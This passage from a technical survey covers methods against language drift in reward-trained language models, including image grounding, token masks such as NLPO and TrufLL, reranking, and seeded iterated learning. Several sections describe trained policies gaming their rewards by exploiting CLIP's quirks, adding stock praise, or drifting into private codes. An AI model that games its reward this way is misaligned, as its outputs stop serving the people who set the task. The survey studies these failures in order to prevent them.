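Dessì and colleagues say the language stayed natural because they started from models that already wrote fluently. This can't be the whole explanation, since Cho and colleagues also started from a captioner trained on human captions. But that captioner had learned to write from captions alone, while Dessì and colleagues built their main model on GPT-2, which had seen far more text. They also used a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the rate in Moratelli and colleagues' experiments.

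The form of the reward may have helped too. Once CLIP gives the right image a probability of 90%, a better caption can add at most ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 to the reward, so there is little to gain from strange additions. A plain similarity score can keep rising as long as the policy finds words that CLIP associates with the picture. This explanation fits the fall in CIDEr on MS COCO from 105.4 to 98.7 when the researchers added ten images that were hard to tell from the right one, since a harder choice would leave more reward to gain. They suspect the harder task made the captioner overfit the quirks of CLIP. They also tried plain similarity as a reward, and the resulting captions identified the right image almost as often, but they give no fluency scores for that version.

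Even this reward can't guarantee a true caption, because it only requires the caption to distinguish one image from the others. A caption with a false statement can still earn the reward if another detail identifies the image. In one case, the trained model wrongly called a cartoon figure a bird, but people still found the picture because the caption also mentioned the figure's pink nose.

### Training with several partners

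Developers can also discourage a private code by training a model with several partners. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018) used a game in which one model asks another ten questions about a photograph that the questioner can't see. After each answer, the questioner predicts the image's features, and both models earn a reward if the prediction has improved. Two models trained only with each other drifted into exchanges such as "do you recognize the guy and age is the adult?", with the reply "you couldn't be late teens, his".

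The researchers then trained one questioner with three answerers, or three questioners with one answerer, choosing a pair at random for each batch of images. Sixty-one people ranked these models' conversations against those of the single pair and of the models before reward training. For the grammar of the questions, where 1 is the best rank, the average was 3.67 for the single pair, 2.24 for the version with three answerers, 1.91 for the version with three questioners, and 2.16 for the models before reward training. The models with several partners identified the image about as well as the single pair did.

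Part of the benefit may come from less training, because each of the three partners learned from only about a third of the batches. Less training can't explain the whole benefit, since the single answerer with three questioners learned from every batch and its answers also ranked well. The models in a group could still slowly drift together, because they learn from each other and nothing outside the group prevents it. Agarwal and colleagues trained for reward over only ten passes through the data, with at most three partners, so their results don't show how long the protection lasts.

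### Text without a picture

Mathematical proofs have no photographs to match, but a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs, could provide a different outside check. The policy would write a proof in English, a frozen model would translate each step into a formal language, and the checker would test whether the step follows from the earlier ones. If the policy started using "even" to mean "odd", the frozen model would still translate "even" in its usual sense and the check would probably fail, whereas a reward for the final answer alone would not detect the change.

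The image experiments suggest two problems with this approach. The translator might interpret clipped notes correctly and let bad grammar pass, so the policy would still need a fluency constraint. The policy might also learn wordings that exploit the translator's mistakes, as the captioners did with CLIP. For computer code, tests could check whether a program does what its explanation claims. A comparable check is harder to find for advice or an essay. A frozen reader could answer questions about the text, and its answers could be compared with known facts, but this would cover only the facts that someone had collected.

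### Costs and use at larger scale

Grounding in images needs more data than most other methods. Lee and colleagues used about 30,000 images with captions in French and German, plus a matching model trained on Flickr30k photographs and their English captions. Human English captions therefore shaped the reward, even though the translation models never saw the correct English during reward training. A developer who has such captions could also replay them directly. With grounding, the developer also has to run each message through the matching model and the language model, and tune a weight for each model.

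Grounding in images suits only a narrow range of subjects. A photograph can help preserve the meaning of "child" or "violin", but gives little help with "unless", "because" or "tomorrow". Even within image tasks, *Dialog without Dialog Data* (2020) tests separately whether a questioner's language drifts on unfamiliar pictures, such as close-ups of birds. Length is also a limit, because CLIP can process only about 75 tokens at a time, while a reasoning model may write tens of thousands.

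In December 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues wrote that several less popular methods, including grounding, had not been used for training on human preferences or at scale. They reran the translation game with stronger translation models but without the image reward, so their results don't show whether it would still help.

*Curing Semantic Drift* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) applies image checks to larger models, vision-language models built on language models with 7 billion parameters, but for a different purpose. It tries to stop a description from matching the image less and less over the course of a single answer, which can happen without any reward training. At each step, the method uses CLIP to score the most probable next tokens, both alone and together with the recent text, and raises the probability of those that fit the image better. The share of LLaVA-1.5's long descriptions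 that mentioned objects not in the picture fell from 52.3% to 38.4%, while the share for two other models fell by only about 4 percentage points each. Because the method never changes the model's weights, the model can't gradually learn to exploit CLIP as a trained captioner can.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) does use image checks in reward training. It rewards long captions according to differences between individual claims, which it verifies against the image, so that the model invents less without leaving out too much. This is closer to Lee and colleagues' image term than a single similarity score is, because it checks what the sentences assert. But it aims for accurate and complete captions, and doesn't test whether the checks keep the language natural. It is unclear whether any developer has used grounding to prevent language drift in a large model.

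## Masking and restricting what the model generates

Before the policy picks each token, a mask sets the probability of some tokens to zero and scales up the rest so they sum to 1. The policy then can't generate a blocked token, however large the reward for it. With a KL penalty or an image reward, unnatural text gets a lower total reward, but the policy can still generate it if the task reward makes up for the difference.

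Most masks use a top-p set, the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.9 and the policy has to choose between an English word and a jargon word. If the model behind the mask assigns the jargon word a probability of 1%, the set contains only the English word, and the policy can't generate the jargon word. If that model assigns it 15%, the set contains both words, but the mask doesn't keep the policy's probability of choosing the jargon word at 15%. Without a penalty, a small extra reward for the jargon word could eventually raise that probability to 100%.

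A mask also checks each token separately, so unlikely choices can add up over a text. Suppose that at every position, a mask built from the initial model allows a token that has a 15% probability under that model, and the policy always picks it. Each token then adds ln(1/0.15) ≈ 1.9 nats to the KL from the initial model, or about 46 nats over a text of 24 tokens. Ziegler and colleagues set their KL penalty to target 6 or 10 nats for texts of that length.

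### A mask that follows the policy

The best-known masking method for reward training is NLPO (natural language policy optimization), which Ramamurthy and colleagues introduced along with their GRUE tasks. They suspected that reward training is unstable largely because a language model has so many tokens to choose from, about 50,000 in the case of GPT-2. NLPO adds a mask to PPO and keeps the KL penalty:

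1. Make a copy of the policy. The copy's only job is to build the mask.
2. For each new token, run the copy on the text so far and find its top-p set.
3. Set the policy's probability for every token outside the set to zero, rescale the rest, and sample a token.
4. Score the finished texts, subtract the KL penalty, and update the policy with PPO.
5. After every μ updates, replace the copy with the current policy.

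If *S* is the copy's top-p set, the policy writes token *w* with probability

$$\tilde\pi_\theta(w) = \begin{cases}\pi_\theta(w)\Big/\sum_{v\in S}\pi_\theta(v) & \text{if } w\in S\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here is one step with *p* = 0.9 and a vocabulary of five tokens:

| Token | Copy | Policy | Policy after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
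| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |

The copy's probabilities for A and B add up to 0.80, which is not enough, so the mask also keeps C, which brings the total to 0.95. The policy gives these three tokens a total probability of 0.60, so dividing each one's probability by 0.60 produces the last column. The mask blocks D, even though the policy gives it the highest probability.

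This lasts only until the next refresh, when the copy is updated to the policy's current probabilities. The probabilities of D, A, B and C now add up to 0.95, so D enters the set and becomes the token the policy writes most often. A blocked token can't be rewarded at the position where the mask blocks it, but its probability there can still rise because updates from other texts change the same weights. The mask therefore drifts along with the policy, and a larger μ only slows the drift. The KL penalty of DeepSeek-R1-Zero had a similar weakness because DeepSeek kept replacing the reference model.

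Ramamurthy and colleagues wanted the mask to change during training, so they compute it from a recent copy of the policy. This copy is better adapted to the task than the initial model, so it should block fewer useful tokens. In their design, the KL penalty keeps the policy close to the initial model. The mask requires storing a second model and running it for every token the policy generates.

### Results on film reviews

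Ramamurthy and colleagues compared NLPO with PPO on the film-review task, in which GPT-2 earns a reward for positive endings. They also removed the KL penalty from each. People then rated 100 texts from every model, with three ratings per text:

| Model | Sentiment, by classifier | Perplexity | Coherence, by people | Sentiment, by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before reward training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 3.60 | 3.10 |
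| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 3.16 | 4.36 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 3.16 | 4.41 |

With the penalty in place, the mask made hardly any difference. Perplexity was the same, and the 0.009 gain in sentiment was smaller than its standard error over five runs.

The mask gave little protection by itself. In the rows without the penalty, perplexity rose by 9.3 points with the mask and by 9.7 without it, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. Both models ended up adding praise such as "worth watching" to any review, and the number of different word pairs in their output fell by about a third. The moving copy is one likely reason the mask did so little. But such praise consists of words that are common in film reviews, so a mask based on a fixed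 copy might also have allowed it.

Consistent with these results, human raters couldn't distinguish NLPO from PPO on coherence, with or without the penalty, but removing the penalty lowered coherence ratings by about 0.3 points for both. The raters often disagreed with one another, so they could have missed a small benefit from the mask. Krippendorff's alpha for coherence, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.12 and 0.21 for these models.

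NLPO did better in a separate set of runs. With *p* = 0.9 and μ = 20, it reached a sentiment of 0.637 at a perplexity of 32.7, compared with 0.605 and 33.5 for PPO. Both differences are more than twice their standard errors. However, this was the highest sentiment score among eight combinations of *p* and μ, so some of the advantage may be luck. Noukhovitch and colleagues reran NLPO in 2023 in a wider comparison of methods.

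Tightening the mask didn't make the language more natural. At *p* = 0.5, sentiment was 0.588 and perplexity was 32.4. Compared with *p* = 0.9, the gain in sentiment was a third smaller, and perplexity fell by less than the variation between runs. At *p* = 0.1, where the mask often allows only one token, the scores were 0.579 and 32.5. The KL penalty was active in all of these runs, so they can't show whether a tight mask could replace it.

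The same experiments give a rough idea of the effect of a fixed mask. Training lasted only 50 updates, so if μ counts updates, as the pseudocode suggests, the copy at μ = 50 was the initial model for the whole run. That setting scored 0.603 and 33.4, slightly worse on both measures than μ = 20, which refreshed the copy twice. So there is no sign that a fixed mask kept the language more natural, though 50 updates may be too few for a moving mask to move far from the initial one.

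A mask can also hurt performance if it comes from a model with little training on the task. In another GRUE task, CommonGen, the model has to write a sentence that contains a given set of words. When Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a small model called T5 on this task without first training it on examples, NLPO used fewer of the required words than PPO under five of the six rewards they tried. With the CIDEr reward, NLPO used 50% of the words and PPO used 80%. The researchers warn that a mask from such a model removes the wrong tokens. After supervised training on each task, NLPO scored higher than PPO on the automatic metrics for all seven GRUE tasks.

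### A mask from a frozen model

A mask that comes from a frozen model can't drift. In *Learning Natural Language Generation from Scratch with Truncated Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Quispe and colleagues (2021) tested such a mask in a hard case, training a policy from random weights. They call the method TrufLL.

The policy received a picture and an answer, such as a black cat and "Black", and had to write a question with that answer. A separate model answered the question, and the policy earned a reward if the answer matched. At each step, a frozen language model limited which words the policy could use. For photographs, this was GPT-2, which was first given 100 example questions so that it would favour questions over other text. For artificial scenes of coloured shapes, it was a small model trained on similar datasets.

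The table shows how often the questions led to the right answer:

| Training | Artificial scenes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the dataset's questions | 30% | 38% |
| Imitation, then reward | 44% | 41% |
| Reward only | 17% | 1% |
| Reward and a KL penalty towards the outside language model | 17% | 1% |
| Reward and a mask from the outside language model | 48% | 34% |
| Reward and a mask from a model trained on the dataset's questions | 56% | 35% |

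On photographs, the policy trained with only a reward wrote "Amazing" repeatedly. Adding a KL penalty didn't help much, and one question the policy then wrote was "The the first time is a bit of the way". With the mask from GPT-2, the policy did nearly as well as models that had been trained to imitate the dataset's questions.

The mask did much better than the penalty here, but this result doesn't carry over directly to fine-tuning. A policy that starts with random weights has to learn the whole language from the penalty, while a mask supplies much of it from the first step. A policy being fine-tuned already writes well, so the penalty only has to keep it from drifting.

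The rule for choosing which words the mask allows also affects how fluent the output is. On the artificial scenes, Martin and colleagues compared a mask that always allowed the ten most likely words with one that allowed every word with a probability above 5%. The separate language model's perplexity on the resulting questions was 151 with the first mask and 3 with the second. In many positions only one or two words make grammatical sense, so a mask that always allows ten also lets through eight or nine that don't. The ten-word mask did give the policy a slightly higher task score, 52% compared with 48%.

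In a comparison by 53 people, the questions written under GPT-2's mask were about as well formed as those from the models trained by imitation. They fitted the pictures less well, because GPT-2 had no access to the pictures and so its mask could not block fluent questions that didn't match them. For the black cat, the policy asked "What color can these cats look like in real life?", which got the answer "Black". On the artificial scenes, the masked policy also asked nearly the same question whenever it was given the same picture and answer.

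The policy may still need its mask after training. While the mask is on, the policy never generates the blocked words, so it doesn't learn from its own mistakes to avoid them. Martin and colleagues tried a variant that corrected each update for the difference between the masked and unmasked policies, and tested it with the mask off. On the artificial scenes, which need only 86 words, the variant scored 50%, compared with 56% for the usual method with the mask on. On photographs, with a vocabulary of 14,810 words, it scored 7%, compared with 35%. There, the policy gave only 8% of its probability to words the mask would have allowed.

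A policy that was fluent before reward training should depend on its mask much less. But Ramamurthy and colleagues found that models could earn high rewards in training and still score poorly in tests if the sampling method changed between the two, especially in translation. Developers who plan to remove a mask before release should therefore measure drift with the mask off.

### Choosing among finished sentences

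An alternative to restricting each token is to freeze the language model, so the reward can't change its weights, and train a second model to choose among its finished texts. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in their picture game, where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to identify it. A frozen captioning model, which was given only the target scene, wrote 20 candidate captions. A second model, the reranker, was given both scenes and learned by REINFORCE which caption to send.

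This limits drift over the whole message. Reranking can produce a text *y* only if at least one of the *n* candidates is *y*, and the chance of that is at most *n* times the frozen model's probability for *y*. The final probability therefore obeys

$$\pi(y)\le n\,\pi_0(y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\le \ln n$$

With 20 candidates, the limit is 3.0 nats, regardless of the reward or text length. If 1% of the frozen model's texts contain jargon, at least one of 20 candidates will contain it 18% of the time, so even a reranker that selects jargon whenever it can won't output it more often than that. The same maximum applies to a good idea that appears in 1% of the frozen model's texts. Raising the maximum to 90% would take about 230 candidates.

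Lazaridou and colleagues tried two rerankers. One scored each caption directly for the given pair of scenes. The other estimated how likely a listener would be to pick the right scene after reading the caption, and multiplied this by the captioner's own probability for it. They then compared both with methods that change the captioner itself. The table gives the listener's success on pairs of similar scenes, where guessing would be right half the time:

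| Speaker | Partner trained with the speaker | Human listener |
|---|---|---|
| Captioner without reward training | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner trained for reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| The same, with replay of human captions | 94% | 71% |
| Reranker that scores captions directly | 92% | 81% |
| Reranker that models the listener | 83% | 86% |

All three ways of training the captioner for reward made its captions harder for people to understand, even with a KL penalty or replay. People understood captions from both rerankers better than those from the plain captioner, but the improvement was statistically significant only for the reranker that models the listener.

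The reranker that scored captions directly still drifted. Its partner did 11 percentage points better than people, a sign of pragmatic drift. It also used "the tent is in the tree" to mean that the tent was on the ground. The frozen captioner must have included that sentence among its 20 candidates, and the reranker learned to prefer it. Freezing the captioner keeps the grammar at the captioner's level, but the reranker can still learn to pick false sentences.

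Pragmatic drift could appear even when the reranker chose among captions that people had written, so better candidates don't remove the problem. Lazaridou and colleagues had more success when they trained the listener on well-chosen human captions and then froze it. With the directly scoring reranker trained using this listener, people picked the right scene 86% of the time, up from 81%. With the reranker that models the listener, their accuracy barely changed, at 87%.

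Reranking suited this game because a caption of the target scene is nearly always relevant. The researchers expect it to work poorly with a general model such as GPT-2, whose samples may be unrelated to the task. Reranking also requires the model to write every candidate in full. A reasoning model that needs 20,000 tokens for an answer would have to write 400,000 to produce 20 candidates.

### Keeping the sampling mask during training

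Masks returned in training large reasoning models, mainly to keep updates stable. Developers often use top-p sampling when a finished model answers questions, because it avoids very unlikely tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, recommends it during reward training too, so that the policy doesn't learn from such tokens. It pairs this with Keep Sampling Mask. The system records which tokens top-p sampling kept at each position as the policy generates a text, then applies the same mask when it computes the update.

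Training has to reuse the mask because each update depends on the ratio between the current policy's probability for a token and the probability with which the older policy sampled it. Suppose the policy has the copy's five probabilities from the NLPO example and hasn't changed since it generated the text. The correct ratio is then 1. But top-p sampling drew token A with probability 0.50/0.95 ≈ 0.526. If training computes A's probability without the mask, it gets 0.50, so the ratio is 0.95, as if the policy had become 5% less likely to generate A.

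The error depends on how much probability the mask removed, so it varies from token to token. At *p* = 0.9 it can approach 10%, half the change PPO allows under a common limit of 20%. A second problem is that the updated policy may move probability to D or E. Sampling never draws those tokens, so reweighting the samples can't show whether the move was good. Reusing the mask gives D and E zero probability in both policies, so the ratio again compares probabilities over the same set of tokens.

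NLPO's pseudocode shows a related mismatch. There, a masked policy writes the texts, but PPO's ratio compares two unmasked policies.

*Stale but Stable* (2026), a paper on reward training with texts from older versions of the policy, gives the same remedy and says that the model MAI-Thinking-1 uses it. The paper's own experiments avoid the issue by sampling from the full vocabulary, which is simpler but allows very unlikely tokens to be sampled again. The paper doesn't report how the two choices compare.

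*DeepSeek-V3.2* claims in a single sentence that top-p sampling with the recorded mask "effectively preserves language consistency during RL training". The claim comes without a value for *p* or scores for runs with and without the mask. DeepSeek also used its language-consistency reward in the same training, so it is impossible to tell from the finished model how much the mask contributed.

The claim is plausible. If one sampled token in 10,000 is in the wrong language, a 20,000-token answer contains two on average, and about 86% of such answers contain at least one. When an answer is correct, the update makes every token in it more likely, including the stray ones. Top-p sampling prevents most stray tokens from being sampled, provided they are unlikely at the points where they would appear.

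That condition limits the protection. A Chinese word may be among the likely tokens right after a Chinese name, and the mask will then allow it. The mask also comes from the policy that wrote the current batch, so it works much like NLPO with a very small μ. If mixed language slowly becomes more likely for some other reason, the mask will start to allow it.

Recording the mask at one bit for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would take about 410 megabytes for an answer of 65,536 tokens. A list of only the tokens the mask allows is usually far smaller. With ten allowed tokens per position and four bytes for each, it would take under 3 megabytes.

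### Forcing a model to reason in one language

To prevent language mixing, a developer can also build a mask based on writing system. For example, while the model reasons in English, the mask can block every token that contains a Chinese character. The list of blocked tokens doesn't depend on any model, so it can't drift, and the policy can't learn to exploit it.

Such a mask can separate English from Chinese but not from French, which shares an alphabet and many tokens with English. It also blocks legitimate uses, such as quoting a Chinese name from the question. It still allows clipped notes, invented abbreviations and Chinese written in Latin letters, so a policy that training pushes toward mixing languages could shift to one of those.

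Forcing one language may also lower accuracy, particularly if developers add the mask only after training. Suppose a model that has learned to mix languages gives 70% of its probability to Chinese tokens and 30% to English ones at some point in its reasoning. Masking the Chinese tokens makes each English token about 3.3 times as likely, so the model continues in English where it would usually have written Chinese. Its later reasoning builds on text unlike most of what it wrote during training.

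Accuracy could drop under these conditions because switching languages helps the model reason, perhaps by letting it express a step more briefly, or because the mask interrupts a model that never learned to work with it. Researchers could test this by training one model for reward with the mask on from the start and another without it, then comparing their scores. If the scores match, the original loss came from the interruption. In a small test by DeepSeek, its language-consistency reward slightly lowered coding scores, which is weak evidence that some loss remains even when the model can adapt.

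### Masks that don't restrict language

Papers on reward training also use "mask" for rules about which text the policy learns from. The policy can still write any token under these rules, so despite their name, they don't prevent language drift.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes Off-Policy Sequence Masking alongside Keep Sampling Mask. Off-Policy Sequence Masking drops a whole response from the update if the response scored below average and the policy has since moved too far from the version that generated it. DeepSeek measures this distance by averaging the log probability ratio over all the tokens in the response.

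Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CARM*, point out that changes in opposite directions can cancel in this average. If one token has become ten times more likely and another ten times less likely, the average is zero. They therefore take the absolute value of each logarithm before averaging. With this mask, a model of 9 billion parameters scored an average of 70.4% on four sets of mathematics problems, compared with 67.3% with a mask based on the signed average. They measured accuracy in mathematics and coding, not how natural the responses were.

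*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) masks responses that hit the length limit, so that truncated answers don't count against the policy. Masking more of these responses made the model's outputs lengthen faster and become less varied.

Another kind of masking applies to agents that use tools. A search agent's transcript mixes its own reasoning with the web pages its searches returned. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reward training, recommends excluding all tool output from the loss and training only on tokens that the policy generated.

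| Mask | What it sets to zero | Limits what the policy can write? |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p mask (NLPO, TrufLL, Keep Sampling Mask) | The probability of unlikely tokens | Yes |
| Writing-system mask | The probability of tokens in another script | Yes |
| Sequence mask (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, *CARM*) | A whole response's effect on the update | No |
| Length mask (*Breaking Training Bottlenecks*) | The effect of responses that hit the length limit | No |
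| Tool-output mask (*What Broke & Why*) | The loss on tokens that a tool wrote | No |

The tool-output mask can still affect the language indirectly. Without it, every successful search would also train the policy to produce the web pages and error messages in the transcript, and the policy's own writing could begin to resemble them.

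## Iterated learning

Iterated learning trains a copy of the policy for reward, then trains the original on a limited amount of the copy's output. The original should pick up what the copy learned about the task without adopting the copy's odd language. Replay and masking instead act on the policy while it trains for reward. The idea of iterated learning comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns them from the one before.

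### Why regular language survives

OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines iterated learning as acquiring something by observing people who acquired it in the same way. Psychologists have studied this kind of transmission since 1932, when Frederic Bartlett asked people to reproduce a story or picture from memory and passed each version on to the next person.

*Spontaneous evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2001) used simulated speakers instead of people. Their language had no structure at first, and they gained nothing by communicating well. But over the generations the language became regular, with sentences made of parts that kept their meanings.

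In *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, Kirby (2017) attributes this to a bottleneck. Children hear only a small share of the sentences their language allows and have to work out the rest. They can extend a regular pattern to sentences they have never heard, but they can only learn an irregular form by hearing it.

A language for 3,125 objects, each with five properties that have five possible values each, can be regular or irregular. A regular language needs only 25 words, one per value, and describes each object with five of them. An irregular language gives every object its own unrelated name. A learner who hears descriptions of 50 random objects will almost certainly hear all 25 words if the language is regular, but has a 1.6% chance of hearing any particular name if it is irregular.

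In the simulations Kirby reviews, regular structure appeared faster when learners heard fewer examples, up to a limit. Irregular forms can survive if people use them often, as "went" has in English. The 2001 simulation produced stable irregular forms when some meanings came up more often than others.

Drifted language is often irregular. The drifted translation model wrote "punk" for "child" only some of the time, so a learner with few examples might never learn this habit. But the bottleneck favours whatever is easy to learn, so a simple, consistent code could be passed on as easily as English.

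The outcome of iterated learning also depends on the learner. Kirby describes work by Griffiths and Kalish, who modelled learners that use Bayes' rule to combine the examples they hear with a prior, the probability they gave each language beforehand. Over many generations, the language comes to reflect the prior, whatever the starting language was. A pretrained network has a strong prior for English, which a network with random weights lacks.

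### The SIL cycle

Seeded iterated learning, or SIL, starts from a pretrained model for this reason. Lu and colleagues designed it for games with a speaker and a listener. In the translation game, the speaker is the French-to-English model and the listener is the English-to-German model. The current pair are the students, and each cycle has six steps:

1. Copy both students to make a teacher speaker and a teacher listener.
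2. Train the two teachers together for reward for *k*₁ steps.
3. Give the teacher speaker a set of task prompts and record its messages, always taking the most probable token. This is called greedy sampling.
4. Train the student speaker to imitate these messages for *k*₂ steps.
5. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener on its messages for *k*₂′ steps.
6. Discard the teachers and start again.

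In the translation game, *k*₁ was 4,000, *k*₂ was 200 and *k*₂′ was 300. The student speaker never trains on the reward directly and learns about the task only by imitating the teacher.

For step 2, Lu and colleagues used the Gumbel straight-through estimator instead of REINFORCE. It samples each token by adding random noise to the log-probability of every candidate and picking the one with the highest result. It then treats that choice as if it were smooth, so the gradient of the German loss can pass back through the English words and give each word its own feedback, which REINFORCE doesn't do. SIL doesn't depend on this estimator, but Lu and colleagues left reinforcement learning for later work.

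The jargon example suggests why greedy sampling matters. Suppose one teacher phase multiplies the odds of jargon by ten, raising its probability from 1% to about 9%. Three phases in a row would raise it to 91%. After one phase, the most probable wording is still English, so greedy sampling produces no jargon for the student to imitate. If the phase were twice as long, jargon would just pass 50%. Greedy sampling would then produce only jargon, and the student would learn it as readily as English.

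Greedy sampling also filters out some improvements, because the student never trains on a better translation unless it becomes the most probable one within a single teacher phase.

### How long each phase should last

Lu and colleagues studied the phase lengths in the Lewis game, where the speaker describes an object and the listener has to reconstruct it. The correct language is the 25-word one described above. They pretrained the models on only ten objects, because models pretrained on more solved the game completely, leaving no drift to study. They used another 30 objects for reward training and the remaining 3,100 or so for testing.

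The language score was the share of words the speaker got right, and the task score was the share of properties the listener recovered. Both started at around 65%. With phases of 1,000 and 400 steps, SIL finished well ahead of reward-only training and replay on both scores. The task score ended higher than the language score for both reward-only training and replay, so the listener was recovering some properties from the wrong words. All three methods reached 100% on the training objects, and the differences appeared only on new objects.

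The researchers then varied the lengths of the phases. For every *k*₂ they tried, the best *k*₁ was in the middle of the range. When the teacher phase was too short, imitation interrupted the reward training before it had achieved much. When the teacher phase was too long, the teacher had already drifted by the time the student imitated it. A very short imitation phase also gave poor results, because the student didn't learn enough from the teacher.

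The researchers also expected a very long imitation phase to be harmful, since a student that copies its teacher perfectly also copies the drift. But it made no difference when the student trained on the teacher's greedy samples. They then trained the student to match the teacher's full probabilities for every word instead, which is a form of distillation (training one model to reproduce another's output). With this change, a longer phase did lower the language score.

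The jargon example offers an explanation. If a teacher uses jargon 9% of the time, a student trained to match its full probabilities learns to do the same. After enough steps the student is identical to the teacher, so the cycle amounts to ordinary reward training. A student trained on greedy samples never sees the jargon, however long it trains. Matching full probabilities gives the student more information per token, but developers who distil this way would need to keep the imitation phase short.

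### Results in the translation game

In the translation game, unconstrained training lowered the English score by 10.2 BLEU, while SIL kept the English where it was and gained slightly more German. The paper's appendix gives the scores at the checkpoint with the best German:

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | NLL of the English (lower is more probable) | Right image found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
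| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| SIL | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

By these figures, the loss of English is 14.9 points rather than 10.2, and SIL's gain in fluency is 14% rather than the 11% given in the main text. Neither discrepancy affects the conclusion that SIL prevented the collapse.

SIL brought no similar gain on the image test. It made the English more probable under a separate language model, but the captions were no better at identifying the right picture. Rare words remained a problem. For a man "in a harness climbing a rock wall", the SIL model wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". For a man cooking burgers on a grill, it wrote "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". Both captions contain "datad", which may have become a filler for words the model couldn't translate. If so, some private code survived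 the bottleneck.

To examine how SIL works, Lu and colleagues compared each student with the teacher it had just imitated. In most cycles, the language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. This is consistent with imitation filtering out odd language, but it could also mean that the student's sentences were blander.

They also stopped SIL after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary reward training. Each time, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept rising. SIL had therefore been undoing the drift every cycle without removing the pressure that caused it. A developer would need to continue the cycles until the end of reward training and then release the student, because the latest teacher has just been through a reward phase without this correction.

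Lu and colleagues found that a KL penalty did worse than reward training alone on both German and English, which they attribute to the part of the penalty that encourages variety. The comparison is less informative than it looks, however, because they measured the divergence from a language model trained on image captions, which had no access to the French sentence, rather than from the initial model.

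Human judges preferred SIL's captions to replay's in 63% of comparisons when they could see the French and 62% when they couldn't, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. A bigger concern is that Noukhovitch and colleagues failed to reproduce SIL's results in 2023, so the method may not work outside the original experiments.

### Adding human data to the cycle

SIL uses human examples only for pretraining. After that, each student learns from a teacher that began as a copy of the previous student. In their follow-up, Lu and colleagues attribute SIL's weakness at predicting human translations to the lack of human examples after pretraining.

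Replay was better at this but collapsed late in training, so the researchers combined the two methods in supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL). The cycle stays the same, except that the teacher trains with replay. The student still learns only by imitation.

With the replay weight α at 0.5, SSIL had the highest final English BLEU of the methods compared and about the same German score as SIL and replay. It predicted human translations better than SIL but worse than replay, and a separate language model gave its English a higher probability than SIL's. SSIL's English didn't collapse during training. The paper gives running times for 200,000 steps, and if the runs were that long, they continued for only about 50,000 steps after replay's English collapsed.

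Lu and colleagues tried giving the human data to the student by mixing some of it into the teacher's messages. Training became unstable and very sensitive to the proportions of the mixture, and even the best version was no better than SSIL. They suggest that imitation removes irregularities by generalising from one consistent language, and that mixing two languages disrupts this.

The mismatch between translated talks and image captions probably made the problem worse, because the student had to learn two styles at once. In SSIL, the talks influence the teacher's weights, but the student is trained only on captions.

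### Does self-training amplify biases?

A model that learns repeatedly from its own output may exaggerate its existing habits. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, analysed this with Bayesian learners that all have the same prior *P*₀(*h*) over hypotheses *h*. A hypothesis could be a rule, a style or a language. In each generation, a learner updates the prior on its predecessor's examples, picks the most probable hypothesis and generates new examples from it. After enough generations, all the probability ends up on a single hypothesis:

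$$P(h)\to 1 \ \text{ for }\ h=h^*, \qquad h^* \text{ a peak of } P_0(h) \text{ within } H_{\text{eff}}$$

*H*_eff is the set of hypotheses that pass the test learners face between generations, such as a task or a filter. If two good hypotheses pass, the chain can lose the one with the lower prior probability, even if the difference is small.

The objection describes much the same process that SIL relies on. English and a private code can both produce correct German, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. Imitation favours English because a pretrained student already gives it a high probability. The same process should also strengthen the student's other biases, such as a tendency to use common words.

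The proof doesn't cover SIL exactly, because it assumes that every generation starts from the same prior. Each SIL student starts from the previous student's weights, so its prior can slowly shift. Lu and colleagues tried resetting the student to the pretrained model every cycle, which is closer to the theory, but the task score soon stopped improving. They kept the student's weights to preserve its progress.

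Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that a chain of learners can preserve its original language if each training session is slightly longer than the last. Lu and colleagues did not adopt this method, because a longer imitation phase might overfit their limited set of prompts, and neural networks aren't the ideal Bayesian learners that the proof assumes.

Experiments with larger models show amplification in practice. Ren and colleagues asked language models to write acronyms, giving them 20 examples and then using each round's output as the examples for the next. The models tended towards acronyms that are also common words. When four of the first 20 examples were common words, the share rose from 20% to 94%. When the researchers passed on only examples that were not common words, the share ended at 25%.

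They also studied on-policy DPO (direct preference optimization), which changes the model's weights. The model writes several replies, another model ranks them by helpfulness, and training makes the best reply more probable and the worst less so. They applied this repeatedly to the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model. Its replies became more helpful but also much longer. Telling the ranking model to prefer concise answers slowed the growth in length with little loss of helpfulness, but a stronger preference for short replies made the replies clearly less helpful.

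A filter can therefore control a bias that someone has noticed. SIL's task reward doesn't control biases in the language, because it doesn't evaluate the English.

### Does self-training cause collapse?

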